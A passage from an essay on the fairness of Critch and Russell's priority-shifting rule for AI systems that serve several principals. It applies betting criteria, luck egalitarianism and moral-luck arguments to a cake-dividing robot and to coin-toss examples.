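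The belief-neutral criterion goes further. Under every shared belief, the expected total is 30 from the bet and 40 from the split, so the split is superior if Alice and Bob count equally. It stays superior as long as neither has more than about 71% of the weight.

The version without weights also rules out the bet. On Alice's forecast, the bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. A robot that gave her the whole cake 70% of the time and otherwise split it would still be worth 27 to her, but 6 to him. A similar improvement exists for every other mixture of their forecasts.

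The same tests can compare the bet with the two fallbacks:

| Plan | What each expects | What they get in total |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 20 | 40 |
| Color bet | 27 | 30 |
| Fight | 21.6 | 27 |
| Separate robots | 22 | 44 |

The bet passes both tests when compared with the fight. Its total is higher, and if Alice and Bob gave even odds on both the color and the fight, each would expect 15 from the bet and 13.5 from fighting. The bet fails both tests when compared with separate robots. Critch's practical argument is therefore strongest when the realistic alternative is a wasteful conflict, and weak when people could do well separately.

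A plan can also depend on events for a good reason that has nothing to do with disagreement. Suppose that Bob gets no pleasure from a wet beach and both children think the chance of rain is 60%. Russell's weather plan would then be worth 0.6 to Alice, compared with 0.5 from a coin toss, and 0.4 to Bob, compared with 0.2. Both children would gain under the same forecast, so the plan passes the no-betting test.

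Both tests have weaknesses. The no-betting test admits any shared belief, even one that nobody holds, because if some of the people are wrong, all of them might be. If the color bet also promised Alice and Bob a whole cake each if the bakery sent two blue ones, it would pass the test, because a shared belief in blue cakes would support it. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that the test requires care about which events to include. The belief-neutral criterion closes this loophole by admitting only mixtures of people's actual beliefs.

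The belief-neutral criterion rules out a bet only if it is wasteful. If half a cake were worth only 15, the bet and the split would both total 30, so the criterion would not rule out the bet, even though the loser would still get nothing. A judge who cares about how the loser fares needs more than either test.

### May people stake what is theirs?

Both tests disregard something Alice and Bob want, and not all economists accept this. In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) responds to Eric Posner and Glen Weyl's proposal that regulators approve financial products only if people will probably use them more for insurance than for gambling. Duffie asks why society should stop two investors who both know they are trading purely because they disagree, if nobody else gets hurt. Duffie calls this the consenting-adults criterion, but allows that harm to third parties,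 and perhaps gambling addiction, could justify stepping in.

Duffie treats beliefs as personal, like tastes, and points out that a person's choices alone may not show which is which. A Bob who gives red a 10% chance makes exactly the same choices as a Bob who shares Alice's 90% forecast but cares 81 times as much about green cake as about red. It seems arbitrary to let the second Bob bet but not the first.

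When the cake is red, though, the Bob who merely expected green misses half a cake he would have enjoyed, while the Bob who loves green cake misses very little. The no-betting paper defends the distinction by arguing that tastes can't be wrong, whereas two conflicting forecasts can't both be right. Duffie also doubts that regulators could tell a bet from a hedge against an existing risk. A robot is better placed, since it must know both forecasts to apply the shifting weights.

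Brunnermeier and colleagues admit that their criterion is "naturally paternalistic", but they limit its reach. It does not correct one person's private gamble, and it does not intervene if reasonable beliefs give different verdicts. The planner must also know that somebody's beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence. This condition makes the criterion harder to use against the priority shift, because Brunnermeier and colleagues set aside disagreements that come purely from different priors, the kind Critch and Russell's theorem covers. If Alice and Bob are both reasonable people with different priors, the belief-neutral verdict may not apply to them. The no-betting test does apply, since it assumes fully rational people, but its verdict is weaker. Economists are still working on which beliefs to use, and *Robust Social Planning* (2025) considers how a planner should choose when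 everyone's beliefs may be distorted.

The consenting-adults argument is most convincing when people stake what belongs to them. Gilboa and colleagues find the case for restricting bets especially strong for institutions that manage other people's money, such as retirement funds. A government that stakes its citizens' influence over an AI is in a similar position.

The size of the stake also matters. Bob can easily understand losing a cake, but it is much harder to understand staking an unknown share of one's influence over every later decision.

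### Critch's reservations

Critch sees a trade-off between fairness and cooperation, since the terms that attract people also penalize those with mistaken beliefs. In Critch's example, taken from the interview itself, a guest might agree to be recorded because they wrongly trust the recording software, and later find that it has violated their privacy. Critch does not offer the theorem as a norm and would add fairness as a constraint on such systems, but does not claim to know the right rule.

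When Filan asked how the work could make the world worse, Critch imagined somebody running the formula so that people end up "unwittingly signed on" to a protocol that looked exciting to each of them at the start. Critch thought this unlikely, but the example shows why liking a plan may not count as permission, since someone who doesn't realize that the plan contains bets has not agreed to bet.

### Leaving after the bet is lost

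Suppose Bob did understand the bet, the cake is red, and he now asks for half. If the robot let any loser take half, the bet would become an even split, and Alice and Bob would each lose the extra 7 they expected from it. If only Bob could take half after losing, Alice would expect just 0.9 × 20 = 18 and would refuse the deal. Bob would also have kept the whole cake if it had been green. That seems a good reason to hold him to a bet he understood, now that it has been settled.

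It is less clear that Bob has to keep betting. In the earlier case of two cakes, Alice gives red a 60% chance each time and Bob gives it 40%. The first cake is red and the robot splits it, so Bob has lost nothing yet. But if the second cake is also red, Alice gets all of it, and if it is green, they split it. By his own forecast, Bob expects 0.6 × 20 = 12 from the second cake, compared with 20 from an even split, so he has a clear reason to leave at once.

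The robot could let him do so by freezing the weights at their current values. Alice would keep her 60%, which is too little to win her a whole cake, so they would split the second one. If both had this right from the start, the arrangement would be worth no more than two even splits, and by their own forecasts each would give up only 0.4. That is a small loss for protection against losing a whole cake's worth of influence, and a designer would need a good reason not to offer it. When people disagree more sharply, they give up more for the protection, and it may come too late. In the 90% case, freezing the weights after a single red cake would leave Bob with 10% of the weight permanently.

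The loser might also back out if no one can enforce the agreement. Critch and Russell leave to future work the case in which principals keep some control over the AI after it starts, but the practical argument for the shift depends on that case. In the earlier example, Alice and Bob accepted the bet as an alternative to fighting. Once the cake is red, the bet gives Bob nothing and he still expects 21.6 from a fight, so the bet has only delayed the conflict unless something holds him to the agreement.

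Filan suggested that institutions such as the stock market, where people trade on conflicting beliefs, seem stable. Critch replied that people have revolted against the stock market, as in the Occupy Wall Street protests, and agreed that an AI that rewarded people for knowing more would not be a stable arrangement. The problem is worst for the rival nations that Critch most hoped to bring together, because they are especially hard to hold to a bet they have lost.

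## Deciding whether the loser took a gamble or met bad luck

Bob has little to complain about if he understood the bet on the cake. But some people lose priority without having made such a bet. Suppose from here on that the cakes turn out green and Alice loses. The strength of her complaint depends on what she knew and what else she could have chosen. The usual way to sort such cases is to distinguish option luck from brute luck.

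### What makes something a gamble

In Dworkin's full definition, option luck is how "deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", where the gambler accepts "an isolated risk he or she should have anticipated and might have declined". For Alice's loss to be option luck, then,

1. she must have gambled on purpose,
2. the risk must have been isolated, which presumably means that she could take it or leave it by itself,
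3. she should have seen it coming, whether or not she did, and
4. she must have been able to decline it.

Vallentyne (2002), in *Brute Luck, Option Luck, and Equality of Initial Opportunities*, explains why knowing about a risk is not enough to make a loss the result of a gamble. Two travelers in a storm can stop or go on, and both know that the chance of being struck by lightning is the same either way. Both stop, and lightning strikes one of them. The victim made an informed choice, but it didn't affect the danger, so this is still brute luck. By contrast, a borrower whose legs a loan shark is about to break can't escape now but could have avoided the danger by not borrowing. The test is whether the person could reasonably have avoided the risk at some point, which doesn't require precautions as extreme as spending a lifetime flat on the ground to avoid lightning.

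Vallentyne also thinks the distinction has to be a matter of degree. It would be strange if a choice that only changed someone's odds from 50% to 50.00001% turned the whole outcome from brute luck into option luck. But it is unclear how to measure the degrees.

### Why Dworkin lets gambling losses stand

Dworkin argues that people who play safe give up the chance of a big gain, while gamblers accept the possibility of losing in order to have that chance. He adds that if winners had to share with losers, nobody would gamble, and winners and losers alike would miss out on a kind of life they prefer. The same reasoning applies to the color bet.

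Brute luck differs from option luck because the victim didn't choose to take the risk. The choice of whether to buy insurance sometimes links the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if someone turns down affordable insurance and then goes blind from a genetic condition, the fact that they are worse off than others may reflect bad option luck.

Nobody can buy insurance before they are born, so Dworkin imagines a market in which they could. Lecture notes for Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) describe asking how much insurance the average person would buy against a disability if nobody knew whether they had it. The state then collects the premiums and pays the benefits to people who have the disability. Their bad luck is still brute luck rather than option luck, because they never chose the level of cover. The 2023 version of the notes adds the worry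 that the average policy might not pay enough to meet a disabled person's needs.

We can apply the same device to forecasts. Suppose Alice and Bob each think there is an even chance that their own forecast will be the right one. The color bet is then worth 15 to each. A policy that makes the winner hand over half the cake is worth 20 to each, so both would buy it, and the robot would split the cake.

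However, this requires Alice to set aside her own forecast. If she still thinks the cake is 90% likely to be red, she expects 27 without the policy and turns it down. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, the people in Dworkin's market know their ambitions, but not whether they have handicaps or whether their skills are in demand. To use this market, we would have to decide whether a forecast is more like an ambition or a handicap.

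### Four versions of one household

Alice and Bob live together and share a robot that follows the shifting rule, starting from equal weights. It divides three cakes, and each time Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. All three are green, and Bob gets every cake, while Alice is left with about 0.1% of the priority weight. If the weights had stayed equal, she would have received half of each cake, worth 60 in total.

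The verdicts here come from applying Dworkin's conditions to AI cases, which he did not consider. The four versions differ only in how Alice came under the rule.

| How Alice came under the rule | Did she gamble on purpose? | Should she have seen the risk? | Could she have declined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She read it and turned down equal weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She could have this rule or no robot | Only in a sense | Yes | It depends on life without the robot |
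| Nobody told her about it | No | No | Not knowingly |
| She was a child and agreed to nothing | No | No | No |

If Alice turned down equal weights, her loss is about as close to option luck as a losing principal's can be. She could have had half of every cake for certain, and she gave that up for a chance at whole ones. If the cakes had been red, Bob would have gone without. By Dworkin's reasoning, she should bear the loss, at least of the cakes.

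Even so, Alice's bet is unlike a bet on roulette, where the odds are known. Butt (2012), in *Option luck, gambling, and fairness*, points out that people often bet against each other because they disagree about the odds. Alice took the risk that her forecast was wrong, and she could judge the size of that risk only from the forecast itself. Someone who gives green cakes no chance at all doesn't think they are gambling.

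But Dworkin asks what a person should have anticipated, and Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's priors. So Alice knew that the person she lives with was 90% sure of green, which seems like fair warning that she might be wrong.

In the third version, Alice believes that the robot always gives her and Bob equal weight, so she expects half of each cake and doesn't gamble. In a similar case that Vallentyne discusses, Smith and Jones each choose between two options that they both reasonably believe are worth 60 each. One is actually worth 100 and the other is worth nothing. Smith happens to pick the good one and Jones the bad one. Jones could have picked the other option but had no way of knowing that it was better. Vallentyne counts Smith's unexpected gain and Jones's unexpected loss as brute luck and would share them, so that each ends up with 50. By the same reasoning,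 Alice and Bob should split the cakes if neither knew about the rule. If Bob had read the rule and kept quiet, Alice's complaint would be against Bob and would have little to do with luck.

Vallentyne thinks people should bear the results of their choices according to rules that were public and in force when they chose, but admits that it is hard to say exactly what makes a rule public. One suggestion is that most people must be aware of it, and a rule stated only in a manual that hardly anyone reads would fail that test. A vague description could also mislead Alice. If she reads in the manual that the robot "learns whose predictions to trust", she may think that only her forecast weight is at stake, and agree without realizing that her interests could come to count for less.

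In the fourth version, Alice's parents accepted the rule on her behalf. Parents take many risks for their children, such as moving to a new city, and may be right to. But Dworkin leaves losses with gamblers because they preferred a life that included the risk. Alice expressed no such preference, so her loss is brute luck. The imaginary insurance market is most useful here, and it supports the even split if the children don't know whose forecasts will be good.

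Asking Alice to accept the rule when she turns eighteen wouldn't fix this if she has only 0.1% of the weight by then. Vallentyne notes that Dworkin's principle that people should keep the gains and bear the losses from their choices applies to choices made from a position of equality, and Alice's position would be very unequal.

### When there is no safe choice

The second version is the hardest to classify. Alice reads the rule and accepts it. She could technically have declined, but then she would have had no robot.

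The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a farmer with two options. One carries a 75% chance of losing the crop to cold weather, and the other a 70% chance of losing it to flooding. The farmer picks the first and loses the crop. It would be odd to call this simply a lost gamble, since the other option was nearly as likely to ruin the crop.

Dworkin's distinction is hard to apply when every option carries risk, and the philosopher Martin Sandbu has proposed a way to extend it. In Vallentyne's summary, brute luck is the luck already present in the least risky reasonable option. The farmer could not have faced less than a 70% risk, so that much is brute luck, and only the extra five percentage points come from the farmer's choice.

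On Sandbu's view, whether Alice's loss is brute luck or option luck depends on what she could have had without the robot. Suppose that she and Bob would otherwise fight over each cake, with an even chance of winning, and that the loser would get nothing. If red and green are also equally likely, she faces a 50% chance of getting nothing with or without the robot. Accepting the rule added nothing to her risk, so her loss is brute luck. Suppose instead that she could have bought a cheaper robot of her own, worth a sure 22. Then she gave up something safe for the chance of a whole cake, so her loss is option luck. The contract she accepts is the same in both cases, so a judge can't classify her loss from the contract alone.

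Knight (2021), in *An Argument for All-Luck Egalitarianism*, describes gambles that no sensible person would refuse. Lucky and Unlucky can each take either 100 for certain or a gamble with a 5% chance of 100 and a 95% chance of 200. The gamble can't turn out worse than the sure thing, so both take it. Lucky gets 200 and Unlucky gets 100. By Dworkin's definition the difference is option luck, but Knight sees no fair reason for it, because both made the only rational choice. Alice is in the same position if only the robot can bake. Without the robot she certainly gets no cake, and with it she has a chance of some. The fact that she could have declined is a poor reason to leave her with nothing.

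Sandbu's proposal relies heavily on the word "reasonable". We can reasonably expect Alice to go without a robot that cuts cakes, but perhaps not without one that manages her medical care. Sandbu acknowledges that a theory of equality doesn't tell us which options are reasonable. Knight reports that Sandbu also worries that if a reasonable option is one that keeps people above some minimum, it seems inconsistent to leave that minimum out of our view of who should get what. A judge who uses the proposal therefore needs to decide what Alice is entitled to before asking whether she gambled it away.

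### A bet that renews itself

Dworkin's definition refers to an "isolated" risk, which fits a lottery ticket better than it fits Alice's situation. Someone who buys a losing ticket loses only its price and can decide next week whether to buy another. Alice accepts the shifting rule once, and from then on she bets her influence over everything the robot does later each time it observes something that she and Bob had forecast differently.

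Alice's three losses are also connected, because they came from one mistake rather than from three separate chances, as with three lottery tickets. By her own forecast, the chance of three green cakes in a row is one in a thousand, which sounds like a risk worth taking. But if the bakery mostly makes green cakes, being wrong about the bakery is enough to make her lose all three times.

A defender of the rule could compare her to Vallentyne's borrower. She can't escape the later bets now, but she could have avoided them all by refusing at the start. That is a good answer if she could see at the start how much she might lose. But losing a cake is much easier to imagine than having almost no say over her own care in ten years' time, so the weight she loses in the long run is a weaker case of option luck than the loss of the first cake.

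It would help if the robot let her freeze the weights whenever she liked. She could then decline any new bet, so she would have less to complain about if she stayed in. The robot would also have to tell her the current weights, because a losing principal can easily miss the shift, as the frozen lake experiment suggested.

### Is a mistaken prior itself bad luck?

People don't choose their priors. Perhaps Alice is sure of red because every cake in her childhood was red, while a child across town grew up equally sure of green. Alice accepted the bet because of her prior. If having that prior was bad luck, her whole loss may seem like bad luck too, even in the version where she turned down equal weights.

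Vallentyne says something similar about the beliefs people start out with. If those beliefs are false or incomplete, that is brute luck, and the person is owed compensation if others don't share the defect.

It is difficult to decide how far back to look for luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the principle that if the causes of something are a matter of luck for you, so is the thing itself. The causes of any action go back to before the person was born, so the principle seems to imply that nobody is responsible for anything. Many philosophers reject it for that reason. But we seem to rely on something like it when we excuse an adult's crimes because of a deprived childhood, and it is hard to explain why we may use it there and not everywhere.

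Dworkin thinks justice should draw the line between choice and luck where people draw it in their own lives. In a passage quoted in *Distributive Luck* (Knight, 2012), he argues that even someone convinced that there is no free will can't live by that conviction, and has to take responsibility for what they chose but not for what was beyond their control. He also holds people responsible for their goals and ambitions, except for cravings they don't identify with. If a forecast is like an ambition, Alice can't disown hers just because of where it came from, since she planned her life around it and would happily have profited from it.

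But forecasts differ from ambitions, as a test proposed by the philosopher G. A. Cohen shows. Some people feel guilty because of a religion they never chose. Cohen denies that their guilt is bad luck that calls for compensation, because they wouldn't choose to be free of the guilt if they could. Alice, however, wants her forecast only if it is true, and would gladly exchange it for a better one. By Cohen's test, her mistake about the cakes looks like bad luck. Other priors are closer to faith. If she expects the harvest to fail because God punishes wicked countries, she may keep that belief through any number of good harvests and accept the losses it brings her.

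Cohen and the philosopher Richard Arneson also disagree with Dworkin about choice. Knight's example is Tony, who lost his job because he kept turning up late. Dworkin would hold Tony responsible because he chose to be late. Arneson objects when someone ends up worse off than others through no choice or fault of their own, and Cohen holds people responsible only for a "genuine choice". If Tony's upbringing has made it impossible for him to hold down a job, both would treat him like someone who is out of work because of a disability.

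On their view, we need to know how Alice came by her prior. She is partly at fault if she could have checked the color by looking in the bakery window and didn't bother, but not if nobody ever taught her how to weigh evidence. Cohen treats this as a matter of degree, so the more relevant information people had, the less cause they have for complaint. Knight's *Egalitarian Justice and Expected Value* (2013) describes a gambler who misjudges the odds, partly from not bothering to do some simple sums and partly from being brought up not to value mathematics. Knight would give this gambler some compensation, but less than to someone whose mistake was entirely blameless.

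Alice could have limited her losses without knowing anything about the bakery, by allowing some chance that Bob's forecast was right, and this does count against her. Upbringing also shapes how willing people are to admit that a housemate might know better, but it seems reasonable to ask most adults to admit it.

### Equal weights and equal opportunities

Vallentyne would rather compare people's prospects at the start than sort out their later luck. On this view, justice requires that everyone start with equally valuable opportunities, taking into account how well each person can use them. In one example, a person has a 20% chance of ending up with 100 and an 80% chance of facing a choice between 200 and nothing. These opportunities are worth 164 to someone who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, but 148 to someone who makes it 20% of the time, even though the outside circumstances are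 the same.

A bad prior can have the same effect. Suppose the bakery really makes 90% of its cakes green. Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and each thinks the color bet is worth 27. In fact it is worth 27 to Bob and only 3 to Alice, so equal weights don't give them equal opportunities, though both think they do. Vallentyne considers two children who seemed to have equal opportunities until doctors discovered that one had a genetic disposition to a disease. Their opportunities were never equal, and the child with the disposition is owed compensation. We could say the same about Alice once we know about the bakery.

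If red and green cakes are equally common, the bet is worth 15 to each of them and neither starts at a disadvantage. Vallentyne would still prefer the even split, which is worth 20 to each, because it gives everyone more valuable equal prospects. But this is only a reason to choose the even split when adopting a rule. If Alice and Bob have already accepted the bet as a public rule and acted on it, then under Vallentyne's position, the robot may not change the terms after Bob has won.

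The philosopher Brian Barry objected that equal prospects are not enough. If a society assigned babies to castes by a fair lottery, everyone would have the same chance of a good life, but the caste system would still seem unjust. Vallentyne concedes that Barry's view matches common sense, but answers that caste systems usually waste talent and cause resentment, so they lower everybody's prospects. Barry's point also applies to a robot that ends up serving only one member of a household, even if all the members started with equal chances.

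### Should losers have to bear their losses?

Even the Alice who turned down equal weights has some defenders. In *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, Fleurbaey (2007) argues that nobody is responsible for being unlucky. Gamblers can control whether they gamble but not whether they win, and although some people like gambling, few like losing. Fleurbaey's example is a motorcyclist who takes off his helmet for a moment to feel the wind in his hair, has an accident and ends up in a coma. He chose to ride without a helmet, but the coma also took very bad luck.

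Dworkin would reply that compensating every loser takes away the risky life that gamblers want. But Alice doesn't want a risky life. The second half of a cake is worth less to her than the first, so she would rather have nine tenths of a cake for certain than a 90% chance of a whole one. She bets only because she thinks the cake is red. Fleurbaey accepts that a government may have to allow some gambling, but denies that this makes the losers responsible for their bad luck.

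Knight argues that justice should cancel out option luck as well as brute luck, so that people get the expected value of their choices. Stephanie buys safe shares, with a 1% chance that she will lose her home, and she loses it. Fiona covers her house in flammable liquid and sets fire to it. If all that matters is whether they could have avoided the risk, neither has a claim to help, but Knight thinks Stephanie has a much stronger claim than Fiona.

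This view needs a set of probabilities to calculate what people could expect. In the 2013 paper, Knight rejects the gamblers' own probabilities because using them would reward overconfidence. Knight also rejects the true probabilities because people may have had no way to know them. Knight settles on the probabilities that each person's available evidence supports, with allowances for people who, through no fault of their own, can't weigh evidence.

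On Knight's view, if the evidence available to both Alice and Bob pointed to a 90% chance of red, Alice should get most of the benefit even though the cake was green, because her choice was worth 27 and Bob's was worth 3. If the evidence supported both forecasts equally well, Knight would take the average, a 50% chance of red, and they should share equally. Knight's view comes close to the priority shift only if the evidence favored the winner, and a correct forecast doesn't prove that it did.

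Many people will find this excessive. Arneson describes two people who freely play a game of pure chance for a lot of money, and sees no reason for society to undo the result. Knight replies that this intuition probably comes from values other than equality, such as concern for people's overall welfare, and that those values may sometimes justify letting the result stand.

In his last essay on the subject, Cohen took a position between these two. Butt describes Cohen's example, in which two people who each have $100,000 bet half of it on a coin toss. One ends up with $150,000 and the other with $50,000. Cohen thinks that the loser has no right to complain after agreeing to the bet, but that the result still isn't fair. By the same reasoning, Bob may keep the cake because Alice agreed, but her agreement doesn't make the result fair. That seems about right for the version in which she turned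 down equal weights.

Williams (2013), in *How Gifts and Gambles Preserve Justice*, defends Dworkin against Cohen and argues that choice can sometimes make an inequality just, rather than merely legitimate. Butt objects that Cohen's two gamblers are identical in every way that matters. If one person takes a risk that another declines, that difference might make an unequal result fair. But this doesn't help Bob much, since he and Alice accepted the same bet. The main difference between them is that his forecast was right, and whether he deserves credit for that is a separate question.

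Elizabeth Anderson objects in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that these theories treat imprudent people too harshly. A driver who makes an illegal turn and is seriously injured would have no claim to medical help, because the crash was option luck. Some defenders of Dworkin reply that we should help the driver out of charity, not because justice requires it. Knight replies that most people who drive carelessly don't crash, so an injured driver has done far worse than expected and is owed help as a matter of justice. On this view, someone who drives straight at a tree is owed much less.

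Vallentyne replies that justice permits a public scheme to compensate gamblers if it is announced in advance, and may even require one. Suppose people can either stay at home and have 7 for certain, or search for water with an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of gaining nothing. If they dislike risk enough, they all stay at home. If the successful searchers have to share with the unsuccessful ones, everyone who searches gets 8, so they all go and end up better off. Alice and Bob could similarly agree in advance on a minimum weight for the loser, without pretending that the loser never gambled.

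Greg Bognar has raised a more basic doubt about whether we can use the distinction between option luck and brute luck to determine who is responsible for what. Citing Bognar, Knight argues that a state which officially decides which risks were reasonable to avoid is judging how people should live. It also insults people who have already lost by telling them that they fell short. Bob does something similar when he tells Alice that she should have known better. Knight's own view doesn't require anyone to judge whether people's choices were reasonable, but someone must still judge what their evidence supported.

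Alice and Bob can avoid part of this problem by agreeing on the standard before the robot starts. They could write down what each of them must have read, and what alternatives each must have been offered, for a loss to count as the loser's own gamble. A judge would then only have to check whether those conditions were met. This doesn't help a child, or anyone else who is subject to the rule but had no say in its terms.

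## Telling good judgment from a lucky outcome

After three green cakes in a row, Bob has almost all the priority weight. If Alice never agreed to the rule, he can't appeal to her agreement, but he might argue that he deserves the weight because he knew what the bakery would send and she didn't. Alice might reply that he made a lucky guess.

### What a forecaster controls

Nagel's puzzle about moral luck starts from what Nelkin calls the Control Principle, which says that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. If two people differ only in ways that neither controls, we shouldn't judge one more harshly than the other. Most of us follow this principle when a stranger steps on our toes and we stop blaming her after learning that somebody pushed her. But we also blame a murderer more than a gunman whose intended victim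 tripped just as the bullet arrived, even though neither shooter controls whether the victim trips.

Crediting Bob with a good forecast isn't quite moral praise, since a bad person can forecast well. But if Bob claims to deserve more influence, it seems fair to ask how much of his success he controlled, since he didn't control the color of the cake. Nagel wasn't writing about forecasters, but each of the four kinds of luck he described can affect them.

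Bob may have had *resultant luck*, as Alice may have when she forecast rain. Suppose a woman in another household has seen everything Bob has seen and is also 90% sure of green, but her cake is red. Her preferences then get less weight and Bob's get more, though they reasoned identically.

*Circumstantial luck* is luck in the situations people face. Nagel's example is a Nazi collaborator who might have led a blameless life if his employer had transferred him to Argentina in 1929. For a forecaster, the situation includes which questions happen to come up. If Alice is a good judge of the weather and Bob of food prices, a robot that spends the year gardening will mostly test Alice's best subject and will give her more weight. It might have given Bob more weight if it had spent the year shopping for food.

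*Constitutive luck* is luck in one's character and abilities. Some people are patient, curious and quick to admit mistakes, partly because of their genes and upbringing, and these traits probably help with forecasting. Finally, *causal luck* is luck in how earlier events determine what a person does. Nagel regards this as the problem of free will. Some philosophers think causal luck adds nothing to luck in circumstances and character. If it rules out credit, it does so for every forecaster, so it can't help anyone choose between Alice and Bob.

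Once we set aside everything that depends on luck, very little is left to assess. Nagel wrote that the area of genuine agency seems to "shrink under this scrutiny to an extensionless point". On that view, nobody deserves more weight for forecasting well, so giving good forecasters more weight would have to be justified by people's agreement to it or by its good effects.

Bernard Williams, who raised the problem together with Nagel, imagined a painter loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art. Williams thought only success could justify the painter's choice, and the painter can't foresee it when he leaves. But only some failures would show that he was wrong to go. If an injury on the journey ended his career, we would never find out whether he could have been a great painter, but we would find out if he arrived safely and painted badly.

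Forecasts can also fail through bad luck or poor judgment. Suppose Bob predicts a green cake because he thinks the baker has bought green icing. If the baker did buy it but dropped the jar, a red cake is weak evidence against Bob's judgment. If the baker never buys green icing, it is much stronger evidence. A robot that sees only the cake reduces the weight it gives Bob by the same amount in both cases.

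### Whether luck changes what people deserve

According to Hales's review of Robert Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck*, the philosopher Hartman argues that some kinds of luck in results, circumstances and character help determine how much praise or blame a person deserves.

Nelkin describes an argument of Hartman's about three people who each plan a murder. Sneezy sneezes and can't pull the trigger. Off-Target fires, but a bird intercepts the bullet. Bulls-Eye hits her victim. Hartman thinks Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, although only luck in their circumstances separates them. Luck separates Off-Target from Bulls-Eye in much the same way, so Hartman concludes by analogy that Off-Target is less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

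In a similar case, three forecasters reason equally well that a cake will be green. The first falls ill before recording her forecast, the second records hers but the shop delivers the wrong cake, and the third records hers and is right. If the second deserves more credit than the first, perhaps the third deserves more than the second. But recording a forecast doesn't seem to earn the second any extra credit for judgment. Nelkin reports the same objection to the original argument, which is that Sneezy and Off-Target may be equally blameworthy.

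Accepting moral luck doesn't settle how to treat the loser either. Hartman argues in *Moral Luck and the Imperfect Duty to Spare Blame* that luck can increase the blame a person deserves and also help create a duty to hold back some of that blame. Similarly, one could count Alice's failed forecasts against her and still have a reason to reduce her weight by less than they would justify.

Other philosophers deny that luck changes what people deserve. Michael Zimmerman distinguishes the scope of responsibility from its degree. A murderer is responsible for more things, including a death, than someone who tries to kill and fails, but the two are equally blameworthy. Likewise, Bob is responsible for a correct forecast and the woman with the red cake is not, but they deserve equal credit. Zimmerman also holds people responsible for what they would freely have done in other circumstances. Applied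 to forecasters, this would mean crediting Bob for the price forecasts he would have made if asked. The shifting rule cannot do this, since it uses only what the AI observes.

Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, also deny that luck affects blameworthiness, but they explain why we might still treat lucky and unlucky people differently. Even if the two reckless drivers are equally blameworthy, there may be reasons, such as deterrence, to give a harsher punishment to the one who kills a pedestrian.

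They say the same about praise. Debbie saves a drowning child, while Edward, who would have done the same, never gets the chance. It makes sense to celebrate Debbie, because her story gives others an example to follow, but Edward is just as praiseworthy. They add that when one of two young siblings gets an unusual chance to behave well, sensitive parents hold back their praise and reassure the other child. If such parents owned the robot, they might want it to do something similar for Alice and Bob.

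Enoch and Marmor's remarks about gambles come closest to the question of priority. An investor who loses money on a sound decision doesn't deserve blame, but it doesn't follow that she should get the money back. So Bob, like the lottery winner, could be entitled to his extra weight without deserving credit, but the entitlement would need some other basis, such as Alice's agreement. Enoch and Marmor also mention the need for incentives, but this is a weak reason here because the theorem takes everyone's priors as fixed before the AI starts. At most, the risk of being given less weight later might encourage people to check their beliefs before they sign up.

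### Success as evidence of judgment

Perhaps we care about results only because they are evidence about the person. Nelkin calls this the *epistemic argument*. We rarely know how committed a would-be murderer was, and succeeding is some evidence of serious commitment. If we knew that two people had the same plans and resolve, we would no longer want to judge them differently.

Enoch and Marmor illustrate this with two handles. Pulling one prevents a disaster that will otherwise kill a hundred people, and pulling the other does nothing. You can pull only one, and you know nothing else about them. You pull the one that does nothing, and a hundred people die, but you clearly did nothing wrong, because you couldn't have known more. By contrast, when a driver hits someone, we can nearly always wonder whether more care would have helped. If we knew that Bob had picked green with his eyes shut,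 he would deserve no credit if the cake turned out green.

In a later paper that Nelkin discusses, Enoch compares moral judgments to judgments about a basketball coach who must choose a player to take the last shot of a tied game. We can assess her choice by the probabilities available to her at the time, whether or not the shot goes in. Enoch adds that how well someone decided predicts their future behavior better than one result does. This suggests asking Bob how he made his forecast. If he has watched the bakery's deliveries for a year, that is better evidence of good judgment than one green cake.

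The epistemic argument is probably the most useful account of a forecaster's success, because it explains why results matter without requiring anyone to reward luck. Credit should depend on how well the forecaster's record separates good judgment from luck. The argument also limits what success can justify, since evidence that Bob judges well is a reason to raise his forecast weight, not his priority weight.

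### A hundred tosses of a fair coin

Coin tosses offer a simple test of how well the shifting rule separates judgment from luck. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot watches 100 tosses of a fair coin. Alice gives heads a 60% chance every time and Bob gives it 40%, so they are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5.

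With 55 heads and 45 tails, there are ten more heads than tails, so the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. Alice holds 98% of the weight. In about 37% of runs of 100 flips, either Alice or Bob ends up with at least that much. If the robot then divides a cake as before, giving all of it to whoever holds more than 2/3 of the weight, one of them gets the whole cake in 92% of runs. They split it only if there are exactly 50 heads.

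A short run is less extreme but still unreliable. After ten tosses, there is about a one in three chance that somebody holds at least 83% of the weight. Luck tends to skew the weights more over a longer run, because they depend on the difference between the number of heads and tails, which tends to grow even as the proportion of heads gets closer to half. The table compares this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, so that Alice is exactly right.

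| Tosses | Fair coin: chance that either holds at least 98% | 60% coin: chance that Alice holds at least 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 37% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 78% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 93% | Almost 100% |

With the fair coin, the lead would keep changing if the tosses went on forever, but one side could stay ahead for a very long time. Whoever happens to be ahead when the robot makes an important decision gets most of the benefit.

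Alice's 98% therefore means only that her prior made this record 58 times as probable as Bob's did, not that she is 98% likely to be a good forecaster. The chance of getting exactly 55 heads in 100 tosses is about 5% whether the coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time, so a judge who sees only this record can't tell whether Alice was right about the coin or just lucky.

The forecasters are partly at fault, because neither allowed for the possibility that the coin was fair. If each had given that a 10% chance, 55 heads would have left Alice with about 90% of the weight instead of 98%, which is still a lot given that she was as wrong as Bob.

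### When one forecaster is right

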